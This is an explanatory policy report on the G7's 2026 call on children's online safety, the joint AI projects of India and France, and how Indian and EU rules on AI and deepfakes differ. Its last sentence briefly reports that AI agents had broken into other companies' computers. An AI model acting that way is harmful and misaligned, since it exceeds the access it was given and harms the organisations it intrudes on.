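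Macron also compromised on the role of parents. In April he told other European leaders that countries should bar under-15s from social media outright instead of relying on parental consent, according to China Daily's *Macron for stricter EU rules on children's social media access* (2026). Six weeks later the G7 ministers agreed that age checks should allow for parental consent "when needed". His government made a similar concession in its revised draft law in September.

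### The leaders' call at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Macron told reporters at the end that they had unanimously adopted nine statements, including a call for a safer digital space for minors. G7 leaders do not sign such statements, but unanimity means that Trump accepted this one.

CR Hoy's *G7 insta a las empresas tecnológicas a reforzar la protección* (2026), another AFP report, names the United States among the countries behind the call. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the United States among the governments that adopted the May principles. The leaders of the five guest countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) also supported the call.

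This was a diplomatic achievement, given that the United States had not joined the Paris summit's statement in 2025. But the US government already accepted child protection as a reason for rules, and the text commits it to little. Companies are to develop age assurance in line with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves American law unchanged.

The G7 leaders were firmest about sexual images, saying that companies "must implement effective detection and removal measures". No other duty in the call uses the word "must". They also said they remained committed to prohibiting the generation of child sexual abuse material. However, companies can detect and remove an image only after somebody has made it. The EU's ban on nudification goes further by also requiring the maker of the tool to prevent such images.

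The wording on chatbots is much softer. The leaders consider it "important" that providers develop default safety settings for young users, including parental controls and age assurance, "in a timely manner". No authority can use the Evian text against a company that does nothing. If a 13-year-old in Ohio talks to an AI companion until two every morning and the company offers no parental controls, her parents would have to rely on an American law, if one applies.

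Young campaigners had asked for more than the pledge. Citizen Digital's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026) reports that, before the summit, 95 young people from 19 countries urged G7 leaders to protect their education and mental health as AI chatbots and companions spread. It adds that campaigners wanted quick regulation of generative AI as well as social media.

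The leaders left out a minimum age, fines, outside inspections and any deadline for companies. They repeated the ministers' statement that recommendation systems should favour age-appropriate content, but dropped one of the stronger statements, that these systems should stop maximising children's attention. Because the leaders welcomed the ministers' principles as a whole, that statement still stands, but only in the ministers' document.

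The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 14 commitments in the call and classed seven as ambitious, compared with 31 of 35 in the summit's declaration on critical minerals.

### The Evian session on AI

On the last day the leaders discussed AI with their five guests and about a dozen heads of technology companies, in a session officially titled "Ensuring a Safe, Rapid and Efficient Rollout of Artificial Intelligence". The session covered regulation, infrastructure and the risks of advanced models, according to ICTjournal's *Des garde-fous pour les mineurs, un cap pour l’IA* (2026).

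Macron said afterwards that the need for regulation had "become clear today" and that governments had to regulate internationally. He said the participants had agreed to work on a platform where democracies could set common standards for the most advanced models and share information about security threats. He expected ministers to finalise the work in September.

The digital ministers took up the subject at an online meeting on 20 October, as Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported from a Japanese ministry release. They discussed steps that developers could take before and after releasing a model. France then issued a chair's statement that mentions a high-level G7 group on advanced AI as an option, but the ministers did not decide to create one. India and the other guests joined only the part of the meeting about children, although Modi had asked at Evian for all democracies to have access to AI models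 that can protect their critical infrastructure.

### Greece, Spain and the coalition

The European part of Macron's "new" coalition already existed. After an EU summit in October 2025, he said that France was forming a coalition on age limits with Cyprus, Denmark, Greece, Slovenia and Spain (Brandstätter, 2025, *Macron renews multi-nation push for social media age limits*). In February 2026 the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced that Spain had joined "a coalition of the digitally willing". Accounts of the membership seem to differ, as De La Feld (2026) names Austria and Portugal among the countries that had moved before Spain, but not Cyprus or Slovenia.

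In April, Macron held a video call with Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of Germany, Spain, Italy, Greece and Ireland (The Star, *Macron calls for united EU front on youth social media limits*, 2026). He wanted them to coordinate their limits on young people's use of social media.

Greece planned to enforce a social media ban for under-15s from 2027 and was pressing the EU for a common European rule, according to Euronews' *EU countries push under-15 social media ban, Brussels presents age verification app* (2026). Like France, Greece can set the minimum age but needs EU law to make platforms check users' ages.

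Spain wants a higher age limit. Sánchez announced on 3 February that he would bar under-16s from social media. In July his government was still negotiating the law, which would also promote transparent algorithms and hold the executives of major platforms personally accountable (La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, *Spain, together with around twenty countries and organisations, launches the International Coalition*, 2026). That accountability is a stronger threat than anything in the Evian text.

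Spain also led a coalition on children's rights and AI, which it launched with France and Kenya in early July during a UN meeting in Geneva. It is the only coalition with a published list of members. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 states, including Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Italy and Japan, but not Greece, India or the United States. The day before the launch, Guterres called for an "AI Child Safety Pledge", which the members want to include in their work.

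The Geneva group is about the design of AI, not access to social media. Its members promise to develop AI systems that are safe and respect children's rights, to exchange good practice and to give children a say in the systems that affect them. Estonia could therefore join even though it rejects all age limits. The group, which has 18 members, is broader than Macron's "club", but membership does not imply support for a ban.

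### What India agreed to

Macron told Modi in New Delhi, "I know, Mr Prime Minister, you will join this club", according to Rediff's *Macron calls for India-France push on responsible AI* (2026). He had some reason for optimism, because the Indian government had already said it was discussing age-based restrictions with social media companies, as China Daily (2026) reported that day. Outlook Business reported that the government was also considering tighter rules on deepfakes for young users. Discussing age-based restrictions is still far from banning under-15s, because such restrictions could also mean safer settings for teenagers or requiring a parent's permission.

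At Evian, Macron said that Modi had "confirmed what he began to announce" in February and that India was "joining this plan". Macron did not define the plan, but he had just been talking about the leaders' call and the responsibility of platforms, so he probably meant that India supported the call, which sets no age limit.

Modi's speech at Evian also supports this, since none of his four suggestions was an age limit for social media. According to IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026), which relies on a statement from India's foreign ministry, he wanted AI systems that are safe by design, common standards and testing, cooperation against deepfakes and fraud, and a fair share of AI's benefits for poorer countries.

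India already has a different kind of rule in its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which treats everyone under 18 as a child and requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company processes a child's data. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply. After that, a 14-year-old in Delhi could open an Instagram account if her parents agreed, which is the approach Macron argued against in April. A 17-year-old would also need permission, so in that respect the Indian law is stricter than anything France has proposed.

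The Indian states of Goa and Andhra Pradesh said in January 2026 that they were studying whether to go further, with bans like Australia's. A state would find such a ban hard to enforce because the constitution makes communications a matter for the central government.

India has taken part in each stage of the French initiative, from the May meeting to the October one. It has joined Macron's effort to make platforms safer, but supporting the Evian call does not commit it to his ban.

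### From an agreed text to national law

The G7 countries disagreed on age limits when they adopted the call. The Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, doubted that bans work unless governments also put more pressure on platforms, and left the matter to parliament, according to The Next Web's *Meloni says banning kids from social media is not a solution*. Britain announced a ban for under-16s the same week. *G7 France*, a publication for the Evian summit, describes the other members' earlier positions.

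| Country | Policy on children online | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| France | Ban for under-15s | Struck down in August; softer draft in September |
| Greece | Ban for under-15s | Planned for 2027 |
| Spain | Ban for under-16s | Under negotiation in July |
| United Kingdom | Ban for under-16s | Announced in June; platforms have had a legal duty to protect children since July 2025 |
| Germany | Possible ban for under-16s | A government committee was studying it before Evian |
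| Italy | Several parties' bills | None adopted by June |
| Canada | Safety duties for social media and chatbots | Proposed law in November |
| Japan | Voluntary measures | Preferred before Evian |
| United States | Kids Online Safety Act | Under debate before Evian |
| India | Parental consent for under-18s' data | Law passed in 2023; 18 months to comply from November 2025 |

Canada's proposal matches the Evian text most closely, because it would turn the leaders' wishes about chatbots into legal requirements. On 30 November, the minister was still discussing it with the provinces, according to Canadian Heritage's *Statement by Minister Miller on protecting children in the digital age* (2026).

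The G7 does not appear to have prompted any law so far. British regulators were already enforcing their rules before France took the G7 chair. The EU's nudification ban makes part of the Evian text binding, but European lawmakers agreed on the ban on 7 May, three weeks before the ministers met in Paris, in response to Grok. The EU KIDS Act came after Evian, but Macron's direct appeals to von der Leyen and the advice of the EU's expert panel explain it better than a G7 statement does.

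The leaders asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026. At the October meeting, France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on online risks to young people, but the governments still have to negotiate its launch. Better evidence would be useful, particularly on AI companions. But the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will then decide how much time the group spends on children.

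## The joint AI projects of India and France

In his keynote, Macron listed five AI projects as proof that India and France were already working together. By late 2026, two had produced something outsiders could examine: a handheld device that answers spoken questions in Indian languages, and a contest to make AI models use less energy. A health research centre had opened in New Delhi. A coalition for sustainable AI had grown, but France runs it with UN agencies rather than India. There was almost no public information about the fifth project, which aimed to improve hospital administration in Bangalore.

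### A device that answers in Indian languages

The device is closer to a talking assistant than to the translation tool Macron described. Its makers demonstrated it on 20 February, the day after his speech. The prototype is a small black box with a microphone, a camera and a screen, according to Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech’s grip on AI*. Its first application is for people with poor eyesight, who press a button, ask what is in front of them and hear the answer in their own language. The device works offline, so people can use it in villages with no signal, and the pictures stay on the device.

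Current AI and Bhashini built it in five to six weeks. Current AI is a non-profit founded at the Paris summit in February 2025. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) lists Google and Salesforce among its backers. The French government contributed €100 million, and total commitments have passed $400 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Bhashini, the Indian IT ministry's language programme, supplied the language models. It started with a budget of Rs 4.96 billion over three years, roughly $65 million at the time, according to Swarajya's *How India Is Using AI To Build The Internet For Local Languages*.

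#### Why dialects are hard for language models

A language model learns from examples, and many Indian languages have few written ones. English has billions of web pages, while Bheeli, a tribal language that Bhashini recently added to its system, has no script. When a word or verb form appears only once or twice in the training text, the model has little data on how to use it and often substitutes patterns from a larger related language. Where there is no standard spelling, people write the same word in several ways, which leaves even fewer examples of each spelling.

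A talking device also needs more than ordinary text. Speech recognition needs recordings matched with exact transcripts, from speakers of different ages and regions, and translation needs the same sentences in both languages. For most dialects, somebody has to create this material. Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said that his staff collected data by "brute force", travelling to many places with translators who wrote the missing texts (Digital Watch, *Inclusive AI*, 2026). He added that some 1.6 million Indian place names were still missing from the system. Companies such as Karya work with local charities and self-help groups to recruit people who record their own dialects, according to Shaastra, a magazine from the engineering institute IIT Madras.

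#### How the device handles a question

Suppose a blind woman holds up a packet and asks in Hindi what it is. The device takes a photo and then uses four models in five steps:

1. A speech recognition model turns her question into Hindi text.
2. A translation model turns the Hindi text into English.
3. A large language model receives the English question and the photo, and writes an answer in English.
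4. The translation model turns the answer into Hindi.
5. A speech model reads it aloud.

With this design, a single large language model that works in English can serve all 22 languages, so developers don't have to train one for each. A translation model needs far less text than a large language model does.

The drawback is that mistakes add up. If each of the first four steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the woman gets a correct answer about 81 per cent of the time:

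0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

For a poorly documented dialect, recognition and both translations might each be right only 85 per cent of the time. The share of correct answers would then fall to about 58 per cent, even if the language model performs as well as before. These percentages are illustrative, because the makers have not published such figures for the device.

Passing everything through English also limits the information the device can give. At the demonstration, Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who organised the summit, described a film about a young tribal woman in Jharkhand who labels images for an American company. She refuses to mark a worm as a pest because she knows from her forest that it eats only dying leaves. Her manager tells her off. A model trained on the manager's label would repeat the mistake even if it answered in fluent Hindi.

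Bhashini's engineers fitted four models into a handheld box by using quantisation, which stores each of a model's parameters less precisely. Going from 16 bits per parameter to four, for example, cuts the memory needed by three quarters. Quantisation usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but Shalindra Pal Singh, a manager at Bhashini, said his team had avoided any loss. The public demonstration was too limited to confirm this, as it consisted of a few questions, including one about chocolate bars, in Hindi and English, two of the best-documented languages in India.

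#### From prototype to product

Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants the hardware to be open because the company that controls a device, such as the iPhone, can decide what everyone else builds on it. The prototype still runs on a Jetson, a small computer from the American company Nvidia, though the prototype's lead engineer said the software could run on other platforms.

The device is now called Suno Sutra, and The Next Web reports that its makers have released it as open source. It is a reference design for developers and is not for sale to the public. Bhashini and Current AI have opened a contest to improve it, in which 20 teams receive developer kits and the winners may get to deploy their work with government departments, according to *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA*. Entries closed on 5 July, and the prizes total at most about $83,000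 (Sustainable AI Coalition's *Vyoma Frugal AI Innovation Challenge*). The organisers do not appear to have announced any winners.

By the summer of 2026, Current AI had awarded only its first grants, worth $3.2 million, or less than 1 per cent of the money its backers had promised. They went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure". That is fair for a project about one endangered language, but harder to accept from an organisation that wants to offer the whole world a public alternative to the largest AI companies.

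### The contest to shrink AI models

The challenge that Macron announced with UNESCO has the clearest result of the five projects. France, India and UNESCO invited teams from any country to compress an existing AI model so that it uses less energy. Under the rules in the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Resilient AI Challenge*, the winner was the compressed model that saved the most energy while meeting a minimum accuracy. A French government team of data experts led the evaluation, and the organisers measured every entry on identical hardware.

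Compression matters most to people with little equipment. One of the three models in the contest, from the Indian company Sarvam, has about 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 60 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary gaming graphics card. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 15 gigabytes, so a university department with a single good card could run the model.

The winners received their awards in Geneva on 8 July:

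| Category | Model to compress | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Voxtral Realtime, from Mistral (France) | Military College of Telecommunication Engineering (India) |
| Image to text | Gemma 4, from Google (United States) | LiteMind, a team from two Chinese institutions |
| Text to text | Sarvam-30b, from Sarvam (India) | Wavestone, a consulting firm (France) |

An Indian army college made a French model more efficient, and a French firm did the same for an Indian model. This is probably the best example of the cooperation Macron described, although it came from an open contest rather than a joint laboratory. Wavestone (2026) reports that its own improvement achieved 45 per cent "resource optimization" with no loss of performance, but "resource" could mean energy, memory or computing time.

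The contest cost the governments little because most of the prizes were recognition, coaching and computing time on an Indian state platform. Whether the contest saves much energy depends on how many people use the compressed models, but people may also use a model more if it is cheaper.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI, which Macron listed separately, promoted both contests. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) launched it at the Paris summit with over 90 partners, according to ITU. By February 2026 Macron counted more than 200 supporters. According to UNEP, the coalition aims to make the environment as normal a part of AI debates as security or ethics. *2026 New comers* (2026), its presentation for new members, says it will complement existing working groups rather than duplicate them. The coalition is a network for promoting other people's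 work, so its number of supporters measures interest rather than energy saved.

### The health centre and the Bangalore hospital project

Macron and the Indian health minister, Jagat Prakash Nadda, opened the health project's centre on 18 February on the New Delhi campus of AIIMS, India's leading public medical institute. AIIMS, Sorbonne University and the Paris Brain Institute coordinate the centre, according to Sorbonne University (2026). It focuses on brain health and health systems, and the engineering institute IIT Delhi also takes part, as NDTV (2026) reported.

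The project was well under way before the summit. AIIMS and Sorbonne University began talks in September 2024 and signed a letter of intent with the Paris Brain Institute a year later, according to Sorbonne University's *RUSH symposium, India 2026* (2026). The scientists therefore had their own reasons to cooperate, which makes the project more likely to survive a change of president than one created for a state visit.

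By late 2026 the centre had produced no widely reported study, tool or clinical trial. Ten months is short for medical research, where ethical approval and access to patient records can take that long. It is more worrying that the two governments left the centre out of the innovation plan they adopted in June, even though the plan has a chapter on AI and health.

One joint project is a pilot between the Indian Council of Medical Research and France's Health Data Hub, a public body that gives researchers access to medical data. The two countries want to share health data with patients' consent and later extend the method to other fields. This could matter more than any single research centre, because a model trained only on French brain scans may perform badly on Indian patients, and vice versa.

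One sentence in the Digital Watch transcript is almost the only evidence for the hospital project in Bangalore. In it, Macron said that a French company, probably H, and St. John's Research Institute would use AI to transform hospital administration. The work could be useful, since hospital staff spend hours on appointments, bills and insurance forms. But neither the joint statement that Macron and Modi had issued two days earlier nor the June plan mentions the project. It is only an announcement, with no budget, start date or published result.

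### From the Paris summit to Nice

India and France built their AI cooperation on the Paris summit of February 2025, which they co-chaired and where they adopted a joint declaration on AI. The joint statement from Macron's visit a year later, published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office, covers subjects ranging from submarines to museums.

India and France also have AI plans beyond those Macron listed. Inria, the French computer science institute, and India's science ministry plan a joint centre for digital sciences in India. The two countries' research funders were preparing a joint call for projects in AI and applied mathematics, and the leaders asked them to finish it early. The leaders also welcomed a digital network to connect innovators, start-ups, businesses and incubators.

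Universities signed their own agreements during the visit. A Paris research cluster that includes PSL University will work with IIT Delhi and the Indian Institute of Science on sharing training data safely, according to PSL University's *AI India Impact Summit 2026* (2026). One method is federated AI, in which a hospital in Delhi and another in Paris could each train a copy of a model on their own patient files, then exchange and combine only what the copies have learned. The files stay in their country of origin, under its law. This lowers the risk to privacy but doesn't remove it, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct details of the files from what a model has learned.

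Macron and Modi met again in Nice on 14 June, the day before the G7 summit began, for Bharat Innovates, a fair for Indian technology start-ups (Euronews' *Macron and Modi meet in France for Indian tech showcase* (2026)). They adopted an Innovation Roadmap to 2030, which makes "trusted AI" a central part of the partnership. In the text published on the Indian prime minister's website, the two countries promise to cooperate on child safety, health data and the governance of advanced models, but give no sums of money (PMINDIA, 2026). The annex lists 19 agreements, mostly student exchanges and research partnerships between universities. AI is a named subject of only one, an "expression of interest" between IIT Gandhinagar and the French car-sharing company BlaBlaCar.

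The governments also created a Joint AI Working Group to focus on governance, according to The Week's *Modi and Macron play nice in Nice* (2026). The group lets officials discuss AI regularly between summits, including whether the two countries want similar rules. The roadmap does not mention the group.

### What is binding and what has a budget

Most of the AI agreements are declarations of intent or memoranda of understanding. A declaration of intent records that both sides would like to do something. A memorandum usually describes who will do what, but neither side can normally sue if the other does nothing. Contracts and treaties are binding, but the clearest examples in the February joint statement do not concern AI. They are India's existing contract for 26 French Rafale fighter jets for its navy, which the two leaders praised, and a newly signed amendment to the two countries' tax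 treaty.

| AI project | Basis | Published budget | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health centre at AIIMS | Memorandum of understanding | None known | Open |
| Bangalore hospital project | Macron's announcement | None known | No public result |
| Suno Sutra device | Collaboration between Current AI and Bhashini | None for the device; both partners have their own funds | Prototype, open to developers |
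| Contest with UNESCO | Published rules | None known | Finished in July |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | Voluntary membership | None known | More than 200 supporters in February |
| Inria's digital science centre | Declaration of intent | None known | Announced |
| Joint AI Working Group | Political agreement | None known | Created in June |

The projects have no published budget, though AIIMS and the Sorbonne already have salaried researchers and Bhashini can draw on public funds. But a project that depends on its partners' ordinary budgets is easy to neglect when those partners have other priorities. France's €100 million contribution to Current AI is by far the largest sum connected with Macron's list, and it supports work worldwide rather than a bilateral programme.

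### What each government gains

France's biggest interest in India is commercial and military. Besides the Rafale jets, the joint statement covers missiles, helicopter and jet engines from the French company Safran, and talks on a nuclear power plant at Jaitapur. Airbus and the Indian company Tata have opened a helicopter assembly line in India that will also produce for export. France also wants to host 30,000 Indian students by 2030, up from 10,000, which would help its AI companies find the engineers they need. India, with 1.4 billion people, also gives Macron a diplomatic partner for his argument that countries can avoid depending on the United States or China.

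India gains manufacturing and technology. It no longer wants only to buy French weapons, so the statement repeatedly mentions joint design and production. Modi was particularly proud of the helicopter line and told reporters that India and France would build the only helicopter able to reach the height of Mount Everest (PMINDIA (2026)). France also supports a permanent Indian seat on the UN Security Council, invited Modi to the G7 and helps Indian start-ups settle in Paris. India's payment network will soon work at major French airports, which is convenient for tourists and promotes a system that India wants other countries to adopt.

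In Nice, India and France set a target of doubling their trade to $32 billion within five years. India and the EU finished negotiating a trade agreement in January, which should increase trade more than any AI project because it lowers barriers for whole industries.

Military and civilian technology may also overlap. In February the two leaders agreed to set up a group to develop "emerging and critical technologies" that would give their armed forces an advantage. The statement does not mention AI in that passage, but small models that recognise speech and images without an internet connection would interest armies, and the Indian winner of the speech contest was a military college.

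## Whether India and Europe want the same rules

Macron told the New Delhi summit that he wanted allies such as India to help shape "the rules of the game" for AI. French and Indian officials can work on this in the joint working group their countries created in June, but it does not appear to have produced any rules so far. India and the EU have each written their own. Their rules on realistic fake images are similar, though India's are stricter in some respects. India and the EU disagree much more about whether a company should have to check a product before selling it.

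### India's reliance on existing law

India set out its policy three months before the summit in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines, written by a committee for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, conclude that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". They recommend governing what people do with AI rather than the underlying technology. For example, the central bank would supervise AI in finance, and the police could use the criminal code against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake.

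Where existing law has a gap, the committee prefers to fill only that gap. For example, Indian law forbids doctors to tell parents the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. An AI model that reads ultrasound scans could reveal the sex, so the committee wants the government to review that law. The EU would usually classify the same software as high-risk because it is a medical device, even if nobody had misused it.

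The committee adopted seven principles, which it calls sutras. One is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution if all else is equal. This is close to the position Vance took in Paris. But the committee also shares many European worries, including biased hiring software, recommendation systems that exploit children and AI that escapes human control. It wants people to be able to overrule AI at critical points. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers.

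Most of this is advice. Companies that follow voluntary codes could receive official certification, technical help or access to supervised test environments. The committee also wants a national database where companies can report AI incidents without fear of penalties, whereas the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents. The Indian design may produce more honest reports of small failures, but it is less likely to produce reports of the failures that companies most want to hide.

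The committee chose this approach because India's AI industry is young, the government has limited capacity to regulate it, and a sector's own regulator usually knows that sector best. The drawback is weak protection. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the government's press office (PIB) from the week of the summit, concedes that voluntary frameworks lack legal force, that responsibility for harm is unclear and that users often have no effective way to complain.

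The consultancy EY, in *AI governance guidelines*, called India's guidelines a good example of light-touch regulation and noted that India had imposed no new restrictions. This was a fair description of the guidelines, but India imposed new restrictions soon afterwards.

### India's binding rules on synthetic media

On 10 February 2026, nine days before Macron's keynote, the Indian IT ministry amended its rules for online intermediaries, the companies that store or transmit other people's content. The changes took effect on 20 February. They cover "synthetically generated information", which means computer-made or computer-altered images, video or sound that people could mistake for a real person or event, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). The definition excludes AI-written text and routine edits such as colour correction.

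A company that offers a tool for making such material must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making unlawful content, such as sexual images of children, intimate images without consent, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people. It must also clearly label lawful synthetic content and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata (information stored inside the file) that identifies the tool.

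Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer with technical tools. The ministry first proposed that labels cover at least 10 per cent of an image, but dropped the minimum size. In April it proposed that labels stay visible for the whole duration of the content, according to Rediff's *AI-Generated Content* (2026).

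India gives platforms three hours to act on a court order or government notice, down from 36, and two hours to act on a complaint about nudity or impersonation, down from 24. On paper, this protects a woman whose face appears in a fake nude better than the 48-hour limit in America and Britain or the EU's rules, which set no fixed deadline, because most of the damage happens while the image is spreading.

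The same three-hour deadline is dangerous when the complaint comes from the state. Indian authorities can order the removal of content that breaks any Indian law, including those on national security and public order, DW reported. A platform has little time to judge whether a video is a dangerous forgery or a joke about a minister, so its safest choice is to delete it. Vance's complaint about censorship would fit this rule better than it fits the EU's narrow ban on nudification.

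### One image generator in two markets

Suppose a Californian company offers the same image generator app in Lyon and Mumbai, using a model it trained itself.

| | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | Documents and a copyright policy for the model; safeguards against nudification | Technical measures against unlawful images; no AI-specific paperwork |
| Liability for harm | National law and EU product liability rules | Existing law; the committee's graded system is only a recommendation |
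| Labels | Machine-readable marks on all synthetic images; users who publish deepfakes must disclose them | Visible labels on realistic images, and metadata where feasible |
| Enforcement | The AI Office, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover | The IT ministry and the courts; no dedicated AI regulator |

#### Duties before release

The company doesn't need a licence in either market. An ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the company avoids the many checks that apply to recruitment software. In both places it must have working filters when it launches. The main difference is that the European regulator can demand documentation for the model, while India has no AI law under which officials could ask for it.

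The Indian and European rules would differ much more for the tool that ranks job applicants than for an image generator. From December 2027, the tool's maker will have to test it for bias before selling it in France. The maker would have no equivalent duty in India, although the committee names biased hiring decisions as a risk.

The company may have more trouble with its training data in India. According to the committee, Indian copyright law makes exceptions only for private or non-commercial use, which may not cover commercial training. EU law is more permissive and lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owners object. For that reason, the committee favoured a similar exception for India, with protection for copyright holders, but left the details to another government committee.

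#### Liability

Intermediaries that break India's rules can lose their safe harbour, the legal protection that Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives them for content posted by others. That is a serious threat to a platform such as Instagram, which hosts millions of users' posts, but a weaker one to the image generator. Section 79 protects only companies that do not choose or alter what they transmit, and the committee thinks many systems that generate content fall outside it. If the image generator is one of them, the Californian company has no protection to lose. It could still face fines or prosecution under other provisions, but a judge would first have to decide how a law from 2000, which counts cyber cafés as intermediaries, applies to software that generates images.

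The committee wants the government to clarify the act. It recommends graded liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the level of risk and the care it took. If the Californian company installed good filters and an advertising agency deliberately removed them, the agency would bear most of the liability. The EU's nudification ban divides responsibility similarly, but India has not yet made graded liability law.

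European law also has gaps. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not give victims compensation, and the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A revised EU directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defective program need not prove negligence. It covers only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological injury but not for damage to their reputation, which is often the first harm a deepfake causes.

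#### Labels

Suppose a user asks for a realistic picture of a local politician taking a bribe. In the EU, the company must embed a mark that software can detect, and a user who publishes the picture professionally must disclose that it is fake. In India, the company must put a visible label on the picture, whoever asked for it. It may also have to refuse the request, because its filters must prevent deceptive depictions of real people. A clear label might make the picture lawful by removing the deception, but a cautious company will probably block it.

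If the user asks for an obvious cartoon of the same scene, the EU still requires the hidden mark, but the Indian rules do not apply because nobody would mistake the cartoon for a photograph.

These differences would be fairly easy to bridge. Under both systems, files are meant to carry information about their origin, and the committee recommends an international group of experts to develop common standards for this information. If France and India agreed on one technical format, a platform in Lyon could recognise a fake made in Mumbai and vice versa. A shared format is probably the most realistic rule Macron could write with India, because neither side would have to change its philosophy of regulation.

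#### Enforcement

In Europe, the AI Office would supervise the Californian company, because the company built its generator on its own model. India spreads the work across the IT ministry, the courts, sector regulators, a data protection board and its computer emergency response team. The committee proposed a small AI Governance Group to coordinate them. India also has an AI Safety Institute, which researches, tests and advises but cannot fine anyone.

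This arrangement can work for a deepfake, which concerns the IT ministry. It would work less well for a general-purpose model that causes trouble in banks, hospitals and power stations at once, because each regulator would see only part of the problem.

### India's turn towards an AI law

By October 2026 the Indian government had changed its mind about a separate AI law. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He wanted it to focus on safety and deepfakes. Two weeks later he said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and legislation was now needed (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). The government had rejected a cross-sector law only months earlier (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation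 on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)).

The guidelines had allowed for this. The committee based its advice against a new law on "the current assessment of risks" and listed new laws among its long-term plans. Vaishnaw has reached that stage much sooner than the committee expected.

The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Brussels had a similar problem when general-purpose models became popular halfway through its work on the AI Act.

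Vaishnaw's statements do not suggest that India will copy the AI Act. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", the committee's term for building legal requirements into the technology. In India's data-sharing system, for example, software releases a person's financial records only with a digital token that proves consent. He also said that industry must take primary responsibility for the risks. A law based on these ideas could strictly regulate deepfakes and cyberattacks but leave recruitment software unregulated. Even so, Macron's hope of common rules looks more realistic than it did in February, when India's official position was that it needed no AI law.

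### The declaration that closed the summit

The closing declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), the only text on AI that India and the EU adopted together at the summit, commits neither of them to a rule. It has seven themes, including access to computing power, skills, science and energy efficiency. Under most of them, the participants "take note" of a new platform, charter or set of principles, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

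The declaration's section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The words "safety", "regulation" and "governance" do not appear in the declaration. It also does not mention children, although Macron, Modi and Guterres had all spoken about protecting them.

IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the declaration had 91 endorsements by 24 February, up from 88 three days earlier. Two of the endorsers were organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it, which would be very unlikely if it required any of them to act.

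The Paris statement of February 2025 was also non-binding, but it had more content. It called for AI that is safe as well as open and ethical, warned against concentrated markets and supported coordination of international governance. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, but both endorsed the New Delhi text a year later.

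The declaration suited the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, because it promises to respect national sovereignty and sets up no authority. China takes almost the opposite position in public, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. Both could endorse the declaration, China as a step towards more cooperation and the United States as proof that countries can cooperate without rules.

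India deserves some credit for bringing the Americans back, since an agreement on advanced AI without them would exclude most of the leading developers. But India got their support by leaving out the subjects on which the US and Europe disagreed. France and India's endorsement of the text is therefore very weak evidence that they want the same rules.

### Whether the summits have become trade fairs

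Critics see the thin declaration as a sign that these meetings are now largely about business. One analysis on the website Tech Policy Press argued that India, like France before it, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event. Another contributor objected that company bosses had a round table with government leaders, while trade unions and human rights groups had no comparable platform.

The critics can find plenty to cite in the programme. The exhibition had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries. One university had to leave its stall after a representative presented a Chinese robot dog as the university's own work. India also set a world record for pledges to use AI responsibly in a single day, with about 250,000.

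The organisers judge the summit by other standards. Vaishnaw called it a "grand success" and said that India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, NewsX reported. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the figure at $200 billion. By either figure, the summit succeeded in attracting investment commitments, which the critics had not denied.

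A better defence is that most countries have no large AI companies and are more worried about being left out than about a rogue model. For an official from Senegal or Bhutan, cheap computing power may matter more than a European debate about risk assessment. The exhibition was also open to the public so that students could see the technology. But governments have limited time for such summits, and the New Delhi agenda left little of it for the most dangerous systems. By the autumn, AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, and the declaration gave governments no common procedure for responding.

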